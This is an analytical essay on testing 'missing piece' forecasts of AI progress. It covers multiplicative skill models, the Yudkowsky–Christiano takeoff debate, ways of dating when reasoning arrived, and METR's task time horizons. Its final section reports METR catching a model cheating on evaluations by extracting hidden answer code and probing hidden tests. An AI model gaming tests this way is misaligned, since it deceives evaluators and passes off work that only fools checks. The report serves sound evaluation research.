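# Testing missing-ingredient forecasts in AI: dating a capability's arrival and measuring the change in usefulness that follows

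## What missing-piece forecasts claim and how to make one testable

A missing-piece forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will become abruptly more useful once developers add one capability it lacks, called an ingredient here. Forecasters have proposed several ingredients, including extended reasoning, long-term memory and the ability to operate a computer. Usefulness means the value of what people or firms get done with an AI system, which can differ considerably from the system's test scores.

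These forecasts are part of an older dispute about whether AI will advance smoothly or in jumps. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued for jumps against the economist Robin Hanson. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the case for gradual progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's history of the dispute, the answer matters a lot because gradual change gives governments and companies time to experiment and prepare, while a sudden jump gives them very little.

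Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the loosest version of the missing-piece idea in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, their book's companion site. They suggest that human intelligence may have needed many factors that each had to be good enough before the whole worked. If so, AI might lag in something like long-term memory, then jump in practical ability "once the last piece clicks into place".

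### Why one weak skill could hold back the others

A small model shows why anyone would believe this. Suppose that a job needs five skills, that an AI system has each at some level *s* between 0 and 1, and that usefulness *U* is the product of the five:

*U* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ × *s*₄ × *s*₅

Each level can be read as the chance of getting one step right, which makes *U* the chance of getting the whole job right. With four skills at 0.9 and one at 0.1, usefulness is 0.066. Raising the weak skill to 0.9 increases usefulness ninefold, to 0.59. If usefulness were the average of the five skills, the same improvement would increase it by about a fifth, from 0.74 to 0.90. So the forecast depends on the skills being complements, meaning that each is worth more when the others are good.

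Economists have used this structure for decades. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social-science research, quotes David Autor's account of Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model. In that model, failure at any one step ruins the product, and making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI, multiplying task qualities as in the formula above.

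Usefulness rises ninefold because the weak skill does, and in a product that ratio is the same whatever the levels of the other skills. With the other four at 0.5 instead of 0.9, usefulness still rises ninefold, but only from 0.006 to 0.056. The strong skills change the absolute gain, which is 0.52 in the original example and 0.05 in this one. "The rest is already in place" is a claim about that absolute gain, so a forecaster who promises a multiple without naming the starting level has said little about how useful the system will become.

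The multiple also depends on how the skills combine. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, use a Leontief structure, in which the scarcest input limits output. If the toy model follows that rule, usefulness equals the lowest skill. With three skills at 0.9, one at 0.3 and one at 0.1, fixing the worst skill then triples usefulness, because the 0.3 becomes the new limit. The economist Benjamin Jones argues in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* that automation always creates another bottleneck that only people can clear. If he's right, forecasters will keep finding a missing piece, and each will bring a smaller gain than they hoped. The same rule also allows a more hopeful forecast. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation* argues that automating almost everything could have far less effect than automating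 everything, in which case fixing the last missing piece would bring a very large gain.

### When the gain would be abrupt

Complementary skills make the gain large but not sudden. If the weak skill improves by 0.1 a year, usefulness in the original example rises by 0.066 each year for eight years. Usefulness jumps only if the ingredient itself arrives abruptly.

A ninefold gain also requires that people aren't already filling the gap. Suppose the weak skill is memory, and users compensate by pasting in their notes, which brings the effective level to 0.8. When the ingredient arrives, usefulness rises only from 0.52 to 0.59, a gain of about an eighth. If users instead fill the gap perfectly, but their labour offsets a third of the value, the ingredient saves that third and net usefulness rises by only half.

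AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, makes this second point against what it calls the "uneven skills" argument. According to that argument, a machine must meet a minimum on every skill before it can replace a person, and by then it will be far above human level on some of them, so those skills should appear in the world all at once. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the full range of skills) answers that new technology can usually assist people before it replaces them. Computers already navigate for human drivers, for example, so self-driving cars will bring no jump in navigation. The group concedes that speed can be an exception, because a fast computer that cannot drive safely cannot make a human driver any faster. Where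 the AI's advantage is speed and the human helper slows it down, removing the helper could still cause a large, sudden gain in usefulness.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expected even the complete removal of people from a process to have a mild effect, because by then they would be improving its output only modestly and would not be a sharp bottleneck. Yudkowsky replied, in their published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), that this poorly describes how horses left road transport or how humans left competitive Go. I expect the size of the effect to differ by job, which is a reason to measure it job by job.

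A jump in usefulness doesn't prove that any ingredient arrived abruptly. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating one task frees time for the others and changes the benefit of automating them too. Firms in the model may therefore automate several tasks at once, even while the quality of the machines improves smoothly.

### How likely such jumps are

Yudkowsky argues that technology rarely translates smoothly into impact. An AI system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's ability, and he doubts that it would have even a tenth of the effect. His examples include Bitcoin, which had no predecessor a year earlier with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which added little to existing techniques but, he says, broke the trend in Go performance. He also makes a pure missing-piece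 claim when he sketches how a mind might come together. In his sketch, chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and adding some reflection gives a human.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so an enormous but easy improvement in those abilities could go unmade. AI companies are selecting for usefulness, so he considers them less likely to miss such an improvement. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee case to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

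The toy model illustrates his point. Raising the weak skill by 0.01 adds 0.0066 to usefulness, about nine times the 0.0007 gained by raising one of the strong skills by the same amount. Developers who want a useful product will therefore put their money into the weak skill, unless progress there is much more expensive. This makes a system with four skills at 0.9 and one at 0.1 surprising in a competitive market. Either developers spent heavily on the weak skill and it barely improved, or they weren't trying to improve it. A forecaster who expects a jump should say which, and why the skill will suddenly become easier to improve.

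AI Impacts also argues that a technical measure can jump while value for money hardly changes. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their muzzle speed passed 500 metres a second, makers would spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. AI Impacts admits that this argument is theoretical and has little support, but it's a good reason to include costs in any measure of usefulness.

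The historical record gives some support to both camps. AI Impacts first judged that jumps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress were rare, having verified around five. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), written after a longer search, reports on 37 technological trends and identifies ten events that each contributed more than a century of progress at the previous rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) lists another 53 events that were smaller or less certain. *A prior for technological discontinuities* cites the group's count that 32% of the trends contained at least one large and robust jump, and also gives a separate tally that found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

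The chance that one named advance produces a jump in one named year must be far lower than a third, the share of trends that had a jump. A trend can run for generations and include many separate advances, and the researchers were looking for jumps, which may have biased their choice of trends. Missing-piece forecasts are therefore improbable by default, though far from absurd.

### Jumps, bends and steady fast growth

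People on both sides use "sudden" for several different patterns of change. AI Impacts defines a *discontinuity* as an advance that pushes a measure substantially above the level expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same gain. The group's example is a 2007 jump in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of progress. A *level shift* is a single jump after which the measure resumes its old pace. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the pace, with no jump at the start.

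A hypothetical measure stands at 100 in year 0 and has been gaining 10 points a year. An ingredient arrives just after that reading.

| Year | Old trend continues | Level shift of 20 points | Slope doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 160 |

In year 2, both kinds of change produce a gain of 20 points. No one can tell them apart from that year's measurement alone, though their forecasts for year 10 are very different.

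Progress can also be fast but continuous. A measure that doubles every year, from 25 to 50 to 100 to 200, gains more each year while staying on trend. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, though each takes one year. "Slow takeoff", the usual name for Christiano's view, can therefore happen very quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that the researcher Tom Davidson avoids the term and instead asks how long AI takes to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them.

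### Turning a vague forecast into a testable one

In 2021 Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". Yudkowsky expected "various jumps" in the ability of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and asked what Christiano thought would go differently. Neither said how large the improvements would be or when they would come, so both could claim success under almost any history of coding assistants. Yudkowsky asked "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" when Christiano proposed measuring the rate of AI progress.

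Christiano's best-known criterion is that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to hold economic output on trend almost regardless of what AI can do, so in his view a flat output curve would not settle how capable AI is. A forecast about one ingredient needs a measure much closer to the work people do with AI. The measure also needs a history of values above zero. AI Impacts excludes quantities that start at zero because the first unit of anything is an infinite proportional jump. For example, the number of conversations in which an assistant recalled last month's project would leap on the day the feature shipped, whether or not anyone got more done.

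A testable forecast has seven parts, and the forecaster must set all of them before the results come in. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that maybe deficits in long-term memory and continuous learning are holding AI back, and that something will "click" once developers fix them. The table restates the memory part of their suggestion as a testable forecast. The thresholds are illustrative, and Yudkowsky and Soares have not endorsed them.

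| Part | The memory forecast, restated |
|---|---|
| Named ingredient | Long-term memory: the system carries what it learned in one working session into later sessions, and nobody has to supply it again |
| Arrival rule | The release date of the first public system that, on 100 follow-up jobs set a month after the original work, succeeds at least 90% as often from its own memory as it does with a person's full notes |
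| Usefulness measure | Value of client-accepted work per dollar, on projects longer than two weeks, counting both the AI bill and the pay of the people who supervise it |
| Counterfactual trend (the path without the ingredient) | The straight line, on a logarithmic scale, through the 24 months before arrival |
| Predicted size | A level shift to at least twice the trend |
| Time window | Readings at six and twelve months after arrival |
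| Refuting result | At twelve months, the whole margin of error lies below twice the trend |

Counting supervisors' pay correctly lowers the expected gain where users already paste in their own notes. Measuring at both six and twelve months helps separate a level shift from a slope change. If the measure is well short of double at six months, passes double by twelve and is still pulling ahead, then memory mattered but didn't produce a sudden jump. If the margin of error includes the doubling threshold, the forecast is undecided. The length of the window is the hardest choice, because slow adoption can delay a real gain past twelve months, and Demirer and colleagues show that the returns to better AI can even dip before they rise. A forecaster who worries about this can ask for a three-year window, but has to do so in advance.

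A failed test would count against memory as the missing piece, but against little else. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that "a dozen different factors" could be that piece, and they say their larger argument about the danger of AI doesn't depend on thresholds at all. Their position is consistent, but it means researchers can't test the general claim directly and can only test the named candidates one at a time.

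## Choosing the arrival date: first demonstration, dependable use or public release

In the memory forecast, long-term memory arrives when a public system first passes a specified test. Another forecaster could reasonably choose the first research paper to demonstrate the ability, or the day free users get it. For reasoning, similar choices put the arrival anywhere from January 2022 to August 2025.

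### Seven candidate dates

The earliest option is usually the date of the first published demonstration, when researchers show that a system has the capability, perhaps with careful prompting and on a few kinds of problem. The first system trained for the capability tends to come later. Both dates suit forecasts about research, such as how long laboratories take to turn a discovery into a product. They are poorly suited to economic forecasts, because hardly anyone outside a laboratory can use the capability yet.

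The date a capability becomes dependable suits questions about when people can delegate work to AI. An AI-written brief saves a lawyer an afternoon if the citations can safely go unchecked, but only some typing if the lawyer must check every one. Forecasters can't set this date until they define what success rate counts as dependable.

The date of paid access suits forecasts about specialists and firms, who will pay for a modest improvement. Free access matters more for the general public, and default access, where the product applies the capability without being asked, matters for people who never change their settings. For most claims about output per worker, the best date is when the capability is integrated into the tools and files people work with, such as a code editor or a company's own documents. This can happen before free access, since a product for paying programmers may include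 the capability long before a free chatbot does.

An economic forecast that dates a capability's arrival too early is almost certain to look wrong for years. Setting the date too late in a research forecast leaves out the years of preparation and makes gradual progress look sudden.

### Reasoning from 2022 to 2025

The table gives one reasonable event for each candidate except dependable performance, and adds two other releases from the same period. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, and DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company.

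| Kind of date | Event | Date | Months after January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published demonstration | Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | 0 |
| First system trained for it, and first paid access | o1-preview in ChatGPT | 12 September 2024 | 32 |
| Paid access to the finished version | Full o1 in ChatGPT | 5 December 2024 | 35 |
| Open-source release | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 36 |
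| Free access on request | o3-mini in ChatGPT | 31 January 2025 | 36 |
| Integration into working tools | o3 in ChatGPT, with web search, file analysis and Python | 16 April 2025 | 39 |
| Free access by default | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 43 |

Most of the spread in possible arrival dates comes before o1-preview, but the last 11 months matter a lot to a forecast that allows only six or twelve months for an effect.

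The 2022 date comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). They prompted PaLM 540B, a large Google language model, with eight worked examples that included the intermediate steps. This was enough for PaLM to achieve the best accuracy yet on GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, ahead of a GPT-3 model with extra training and a separate checker for its answers.

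Even this date is open to dispute. A survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), credits Nye and colleagues with an earlier method called "scratchpads", in which models wrote out intermediate computations, mostly for programs. Nye and colleagues used extra training as well as prompting, so a literal reading of "first system trained for the capability" could give a date earlier than the first row of the table. The rule identifies o1-preview as the first system only if it specifies the kind of training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes that training as large-scale reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, applied to the model's chain of thought.

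The o1-preview release also gave the public fairly limited access. Paying subscribers got 30 messages a week, raised to 50 five days later (OpenAI, 2024). The model couldn't browse the web or accept files, and OpenAI expected its existing general model, GPT-4o, to be more capable "for many common cases" in the near term. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that a reasoning model solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, against 13% for GPT-4o. The 83% came from tests of the next update, which subscribers didn't yet have. Dating that result to 12 September would therefore combine the later model's score with o1-preview's release date.

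VentureBeat (2024) reported that the full o1 reached Plus and Team subscribers on 5 December. Unlimited use required a new $200-a-month plan (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). Developers got access in mid-December, but only if they were spending at least $1,000 a month on OpenAI's services (SiliconANGLE, 2024, *OpenAI makes the full version of its o1 reasoning model available*). "Paid access" could therefore mean access at $20, $200 or $1,000 a month, and a careful dating rule would specify which.

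Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) shows that DeepSeek-R1 was released before o3-mini, which came out on 31 January. The date of an open-source release is a good one for forecasts about what outside developers will build, because from then on they don't depend on one company's prices and limits.

Sources disagree about when free ChatGPT users first got access to a reasoning model. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that free users could try o3-mini by choosing "Reason" in the message box, and said this was the first time ChatGPT had offered them a reasoning model. The Decoder said the same of GPT-5, which was released 188 days later. Its reporter may have meant automatic access, which was new in August, but a forecaster who relied on that article would date free access about six months too late.

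A rule that dates arrival by default access should also say how long that access has to last. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. On 11 December, 18 weeks after launch, OpenAI ended the automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In 2026 free users again had to ask for reasoning, through a "Thinking" option in a menu in March (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*) and a think button later in the year (Digital Trends' *ChatGPT enables unlimited chats on free accounts and upgrades to newer models*). The ingredient was still available to them, but no longer by default.

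### Abilities that a model already has

Wei and colleagues didn't train PaLM to reason, so much of the ability must have been in the model before they wrote their prompt. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes an even simpler method, adding the instruction "Let's think step by step". A *latent capability* is an ability that a model has but that ordinary use doesn't bring out. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools and further training to bring it out.

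Because of latent capability, a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The same model may fail in March and pass in June because someone has found a better prompt. The March failure showed only that one prompt, one set of tools and one amount of effort didn't reveal the ability. Even professional testers have this difficulty. *OpenAI o1* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes a statement that METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities" of the o1 models in the time it had with them. The date of a first demonstration is therefore only the latest date at which the ability can have appeared.

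Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how large such hidden gains can be. They surveyed five kinds of improvement that developers make after a model's initial training:

- tool use
- prompting methods
- scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work into steps
- solution selection, which means generating several answers and picking one
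- data generation

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" compares techniques applied after a model's initial training by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which developers would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20.

A factor like this can be converted into time. If, for illustration, developers quadruple training computation every year, a factor of 5 is worth log 5 / log 4 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months, and a factor of 20 is worth about 26 months. Someone who tests only bare models could therefore date an ability one or two years later than someone who tests them with the best available additions. These numbers can't be used to correct the date of any particular ingredient, because each improvement helps with some tasks more than others.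 The survey also involved no new experiments and relied on benchmark scores from 2023 or earlier. It found that further training typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many groups could bring out an ability long after a model's release.

A company's finished product can understate what the underlying model can do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that models fresh from their initial training were far better than people at predicting a blogger's gender from their writing. Neither prompts with human-written labels nor commercial post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a product, made full use of this ability.

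The same paper also describes a case where elicitation couldn't work. The researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked a model only to judge which poem was better. The model did no better than chance because it had no way to know about this preference. Elicitation can only bring out what a model has already learned, so some missing ingredients have to come from new training or new information.

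*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) rewords test questions and scores each model in two ways. It estimates latent ability by counting a question as correct if the model answers any version correctly, and reliable ability by requiring a correct answer to every version. The ordinary single-prompt score lies between the two. The estimate of latent ability can be too high, because random guessing on five wordings of a four-choice question would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Anyone who dates an ability by a single success therefore has to allow for luck.

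The gap in that study was widest for middling models and narrower for stronger ones. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) finds something similar for grammar. It compares accuracy measured from a model's probabilities with accuracy when researchers ask the model in a prompt. In Google's Gemma 3 models before post-training, the gap for the languages with the most training data fell from 0.473 in the smallest model to 0.070 in the largest. If the gap also shrinks for other abilities, simple tests of stronger models will miss less, and dates for new ingredients will be less doubtful than the date for reasoning. But two studies, one of question answering and one of grammar, aren't much evidence that it will.

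A model may also contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Structured but Silent* (2026) looks in models' internal activity for signs of which capability a user's request calls for, and compares these with what the models can state. The authors caution that the gap they found doesn't rule out the models stating this information under other prompts or training, and they didn't test whether the models use it when choosing tools. All four models were small. A forecast about usefulness shouldn't count an ability that nobody can yet draw out in practice, even if researchers can clearly detect it. The arrival rule should therefore specify how much elicitation is allowed, such as ordinary users typing a request or a specialist team spending a month building software around the model.

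### Releases that bundle several ingredients

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) presents GPT-5 as uniting the company's earlier work on GPT-4o, reasoning, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and advanced mathematics. The release also changed the default model for free users. If people's work improved sharply that August, any of these could be responsible, because they would all share the same arrival date.

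Earlier releases also combined several changes. According to Quartz, the full o1 could take images and was faster than the preview, which users had called "way too slow". It also made 34% fewer mistakes in OpenAI's own tests. o3-mini was cheaper than o1 and came with web search. By contrast, o1-preview added reasoning but took away browsing and file uploads, so a study of its users could find little benefit even if reasoning itself was very valuable.

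When two skills multiply each other's effect, it is hard to say how much each contributed to a gain in usefulness. Suppose usefulness is the product of reasoning and tool use, and one release raises both from 0.3 to 0.9. Usefulness rises from 0.09 to 0.81, a gain of 0.72. If reasoning had improved first, it would have added 0.18, and tool use would then have added 0.54. If tool use had improved first, reasoning would have added 0.54. Reasoning's share of the gain is therefore a quarter or three quarters depending on the order, even though reasoning improves by the same amount in both cases.

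Researchers can sometimes separate the ingredients by varying one of them within a single product. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list low, medium and high reasoning effort for o3-mini. A study could give one group the low setting and a similar group the high one, while keeping the model, its price plan and its other features the same. This comparison would measure the value of more reasoning, but not the value of training a model to reason, because the model has that training at both settings. The researchers would also need to log the settings, because a product's settings can change. OpenAI changed the thinking time of GPT-5.2 several times in January and February 2026, once by accident, and warns that thinking times aren't comparable between models.

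Where no such comparison is possible, the forecaster can still test the bundle as a whole. If usefulness jumps, the forecaster can attribute the jump to the bundle but will not know whether the single ingredient caused it.

### How a late choice of date rescues a forecast

Suppose someone predicts that reasoning will bring a jump in usefulness within six months of its arrival, but doesn't define "arrival". Six-month windows starting with the releases of o1-preview, full o1, o3-mini, o3 and GPT-5 together cover every day from 12 September 2024 to 7 February 2026. A jump at any point in those 17 months would confirm the prediction. If there is no jump, the forecaster can still say that reasoning hasn't properly arrived, and point out that free users lost automatic access in December. A sceptic can equally date the arrival to January 2022 and say that the same prediction had already failed two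 years before o1-preview came out.

A forecaster who can choose the window afterwards is also more likely to succeed by luck. If an unrelated jump in usefulness appears in one window in ten, a forecaster with a single window has a 10% chance of a false success. With five separate windows, the chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). It is lower if the windows overlap and higher if the forecaster can also choose the usefulness measure afterwards.

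The way to prevent this is to write the arrival rule before anyone has seen the outcome, in enough detail that a stranger with the company's announcements would pick the same day. For a forecast about the general public, a rule for reasoning could have read as follows:

The arrival date for reasoning is the day OpenAI starts giving free ChatGPT users automatic access to a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers, as long as the access lasts at least 90 days. The date comes from OpenAI's announcements. If no release qualifies by the end of 2026, the forecast counts as untested.

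GPT-5 passes because free users had automatic access for 126 days. If the rule had required 180 days, GPT-5 would have failed and the forecast would still have no start date. Neither threshold is obviously right, so the forecaster has to choose one before the result is known. The definition of "begins" also matters, because OpenAI described the GPT-5 release as a slow rollout. The choice of record matters too, because OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* have no entry for the full o1, and a rule that relied on that page alone would have missed the December 2024 release.

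The forecaster should choose the kind of date based on who has to benefit for the forecast to come true, and should say in advance how the test will treat a release that also includes other ingredients. Other dates can still serve as checks if the forecaster names them beforehand and publishes the results for every date, even if usefulness jumps after only one.

It's too late to choose a date for reasoning without knowing what followed. An analyst can still base the date on the wording of the original forecast, without consulting the usefulness data, and then repeat the test with the other dates in the table. If the verdict changes between 12 September 2024 and 7 August 2025, the analyst should report that it depends on the date.

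## How the arrival date moves with the success rate required

The date when a capability becomes dependable varies with the success rate required. In METR's tests, the best AI models had about a 50% chance by early 2025 of completing a software task that takes a person an hour. They probably didn't reach 80% until the following winter, and nobody can yet measure when they will reach 99%.

### How small errors add up

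Suppose a job has 20 steps, any one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of jobs (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish 82%.

The table follows a system whose error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Success per step | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 36% |
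| 3 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 78% |

Scores on individual steps show a fairly good system becoming very good, with a smaller gain each year. Scores on finished jobs show the same system going from useless to succeeding more often than not within three years. This apparent jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, since the system only made steady progress on every step, but someone who saw only the job scores might well conclude that developers had supplied a missing ingredient.

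The jump can still matter to customers. If getting 19 of 20 steps right is no use to the buyer, usefulness does rise as fast as the figures in the right-hand column. But a forecaster who wants to attribute the jump to an ingredient should also check the scores per step, because an ingredient that arrived abruptly should cause a break there too.

Requiring a higher success rate also causes long delays. The system needs an error rate per step of 3.4% to finish half of the jobs, 1.1% to finish 80%, and 0.05% to finish 99%. If the error rate keeps halving each year, the system reaches 80% about 1.6 years after it reaches 50%, and 99% another 4.5 years later.

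Some evidence suggests that long sequences are the main difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that AI agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. But real agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes, so the 20-step model is only a rough guide.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

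METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

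If *t* is the human time for a task and *H*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *H*₅₀)^*b*)

The number *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

*H*₈₀ = *H*₅₀ / 4^(1/*b*)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, so *b* is ln 4 / ln 10.7, or 0.58. For GPT-5, released three months earlier, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. That is a ratio of 5.5, which makes *b* 0.81. The two fitted curves imply these success rates:

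| Human time for the task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

The frontier's 50% horizon more than doubled in three months, while its 80% horizon rose by two minutes. This difference may not mean much, because METR fits each model's curve with only two numbers. METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% one. If a model improves on very long tasks, its fitted curve becomes flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model has got no worse at short tasks.

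If errors were independent, with a constant risk of failure per minute, the 50% horizon would always be 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). The measured ratios are much larger, so length explains only part of a task's difficulty. Even among tasks of similar length, those lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

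### Dating a one-hour capability

Suppose a forecaster counts AI as having "arrived" when a model can do software tasks that take a person an hour. At a 50% success rate, the date is probably February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the date depends on which version of METR's task suite the forecaster uses, because METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of exactly 60 minutes on the new suite but only 56 on the old one. On the old suite, the arrival date moves to April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, which had a horizon of 94 minutes.

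The margin of error for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new suite runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Horizons on that suite doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, so the range covers about seven months of progress, and a rule that names a single day is much more precise than the data. For o3, the whole margin on the new suite is above an hour, so April 2025 is the safer date.

The date for 80% is less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 still had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes in November 2025. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and about half that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Dividing these by 10.7 or 5.5, the ratios of 50% to 80% horizons in the earlier models, gives rough 80% horizons of 67 or 131 minutes for Opus 4.6 and 34 or 66 minutes for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 passes one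 hour with either ratio, but GPT-5.2 passes only with the lower one. February 2026 is therefore the best estimate, though December 2025 is possible.

| Success rate on one-hour tasks | First model to reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (new suite) or o3 (old suite) | February or April 2025 |
| 80% | Claude Opus 4.6, or possibly GPT-5.2 (inferred) | February 2026, or possibly December 2025 |
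| 99% | Unknown | No measurement possible yet |

The size of this delay isn't surprising. A ratio of 5.5 is 2.5 doublings and a ratio of 10.7 is 3.4 doublings. At 131 days each, a model should reach a given length at 80% between 11 and 15 months after another reached it at 50%. METR's faster estimate for the period since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, would make the delay between 7 and 10 months. (Whether the trend bent in 2024 is a separate question, which needs a test of its own.)

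The same arithmetic gives unreliable figures at a 99% success rate. The fitted curves would put the 99% horizon at about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of flaws, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero.

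The arrival date also depends on whose hour is saved. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, so a specialist who knows the code could often finish sooner. A forecast about saving an hour of that specialist's time therefore has to use a METR task longer than an hour, which gives a later arrival date.

Revisions to the measurements can also move the dates, even when the models don't change. The larger suite raised the estimated horizon for GPT-5 by 55% and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A forecaster should therefore name the version of the suite in the arrival rule and say what happens if METR replaces it before a model qualifies.

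### Where the measurements run out

To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it's running short of them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it puts at eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee concludes that its apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

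Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR reported three estimates of the 50% horizon:

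| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A forecaster waiting for a model that could do a 40-hour task would conclude that it had arrived under the second and third rules but not the first. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The first rule makes the most sense for a forecast about usefulness, because a client who ordered a working program gains nothing from one that merely fools the tests. It may still understate the model's ability, since the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the cheating attempts isn't neutral either, because it left METR without data on several of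 the long tasks it most needed.

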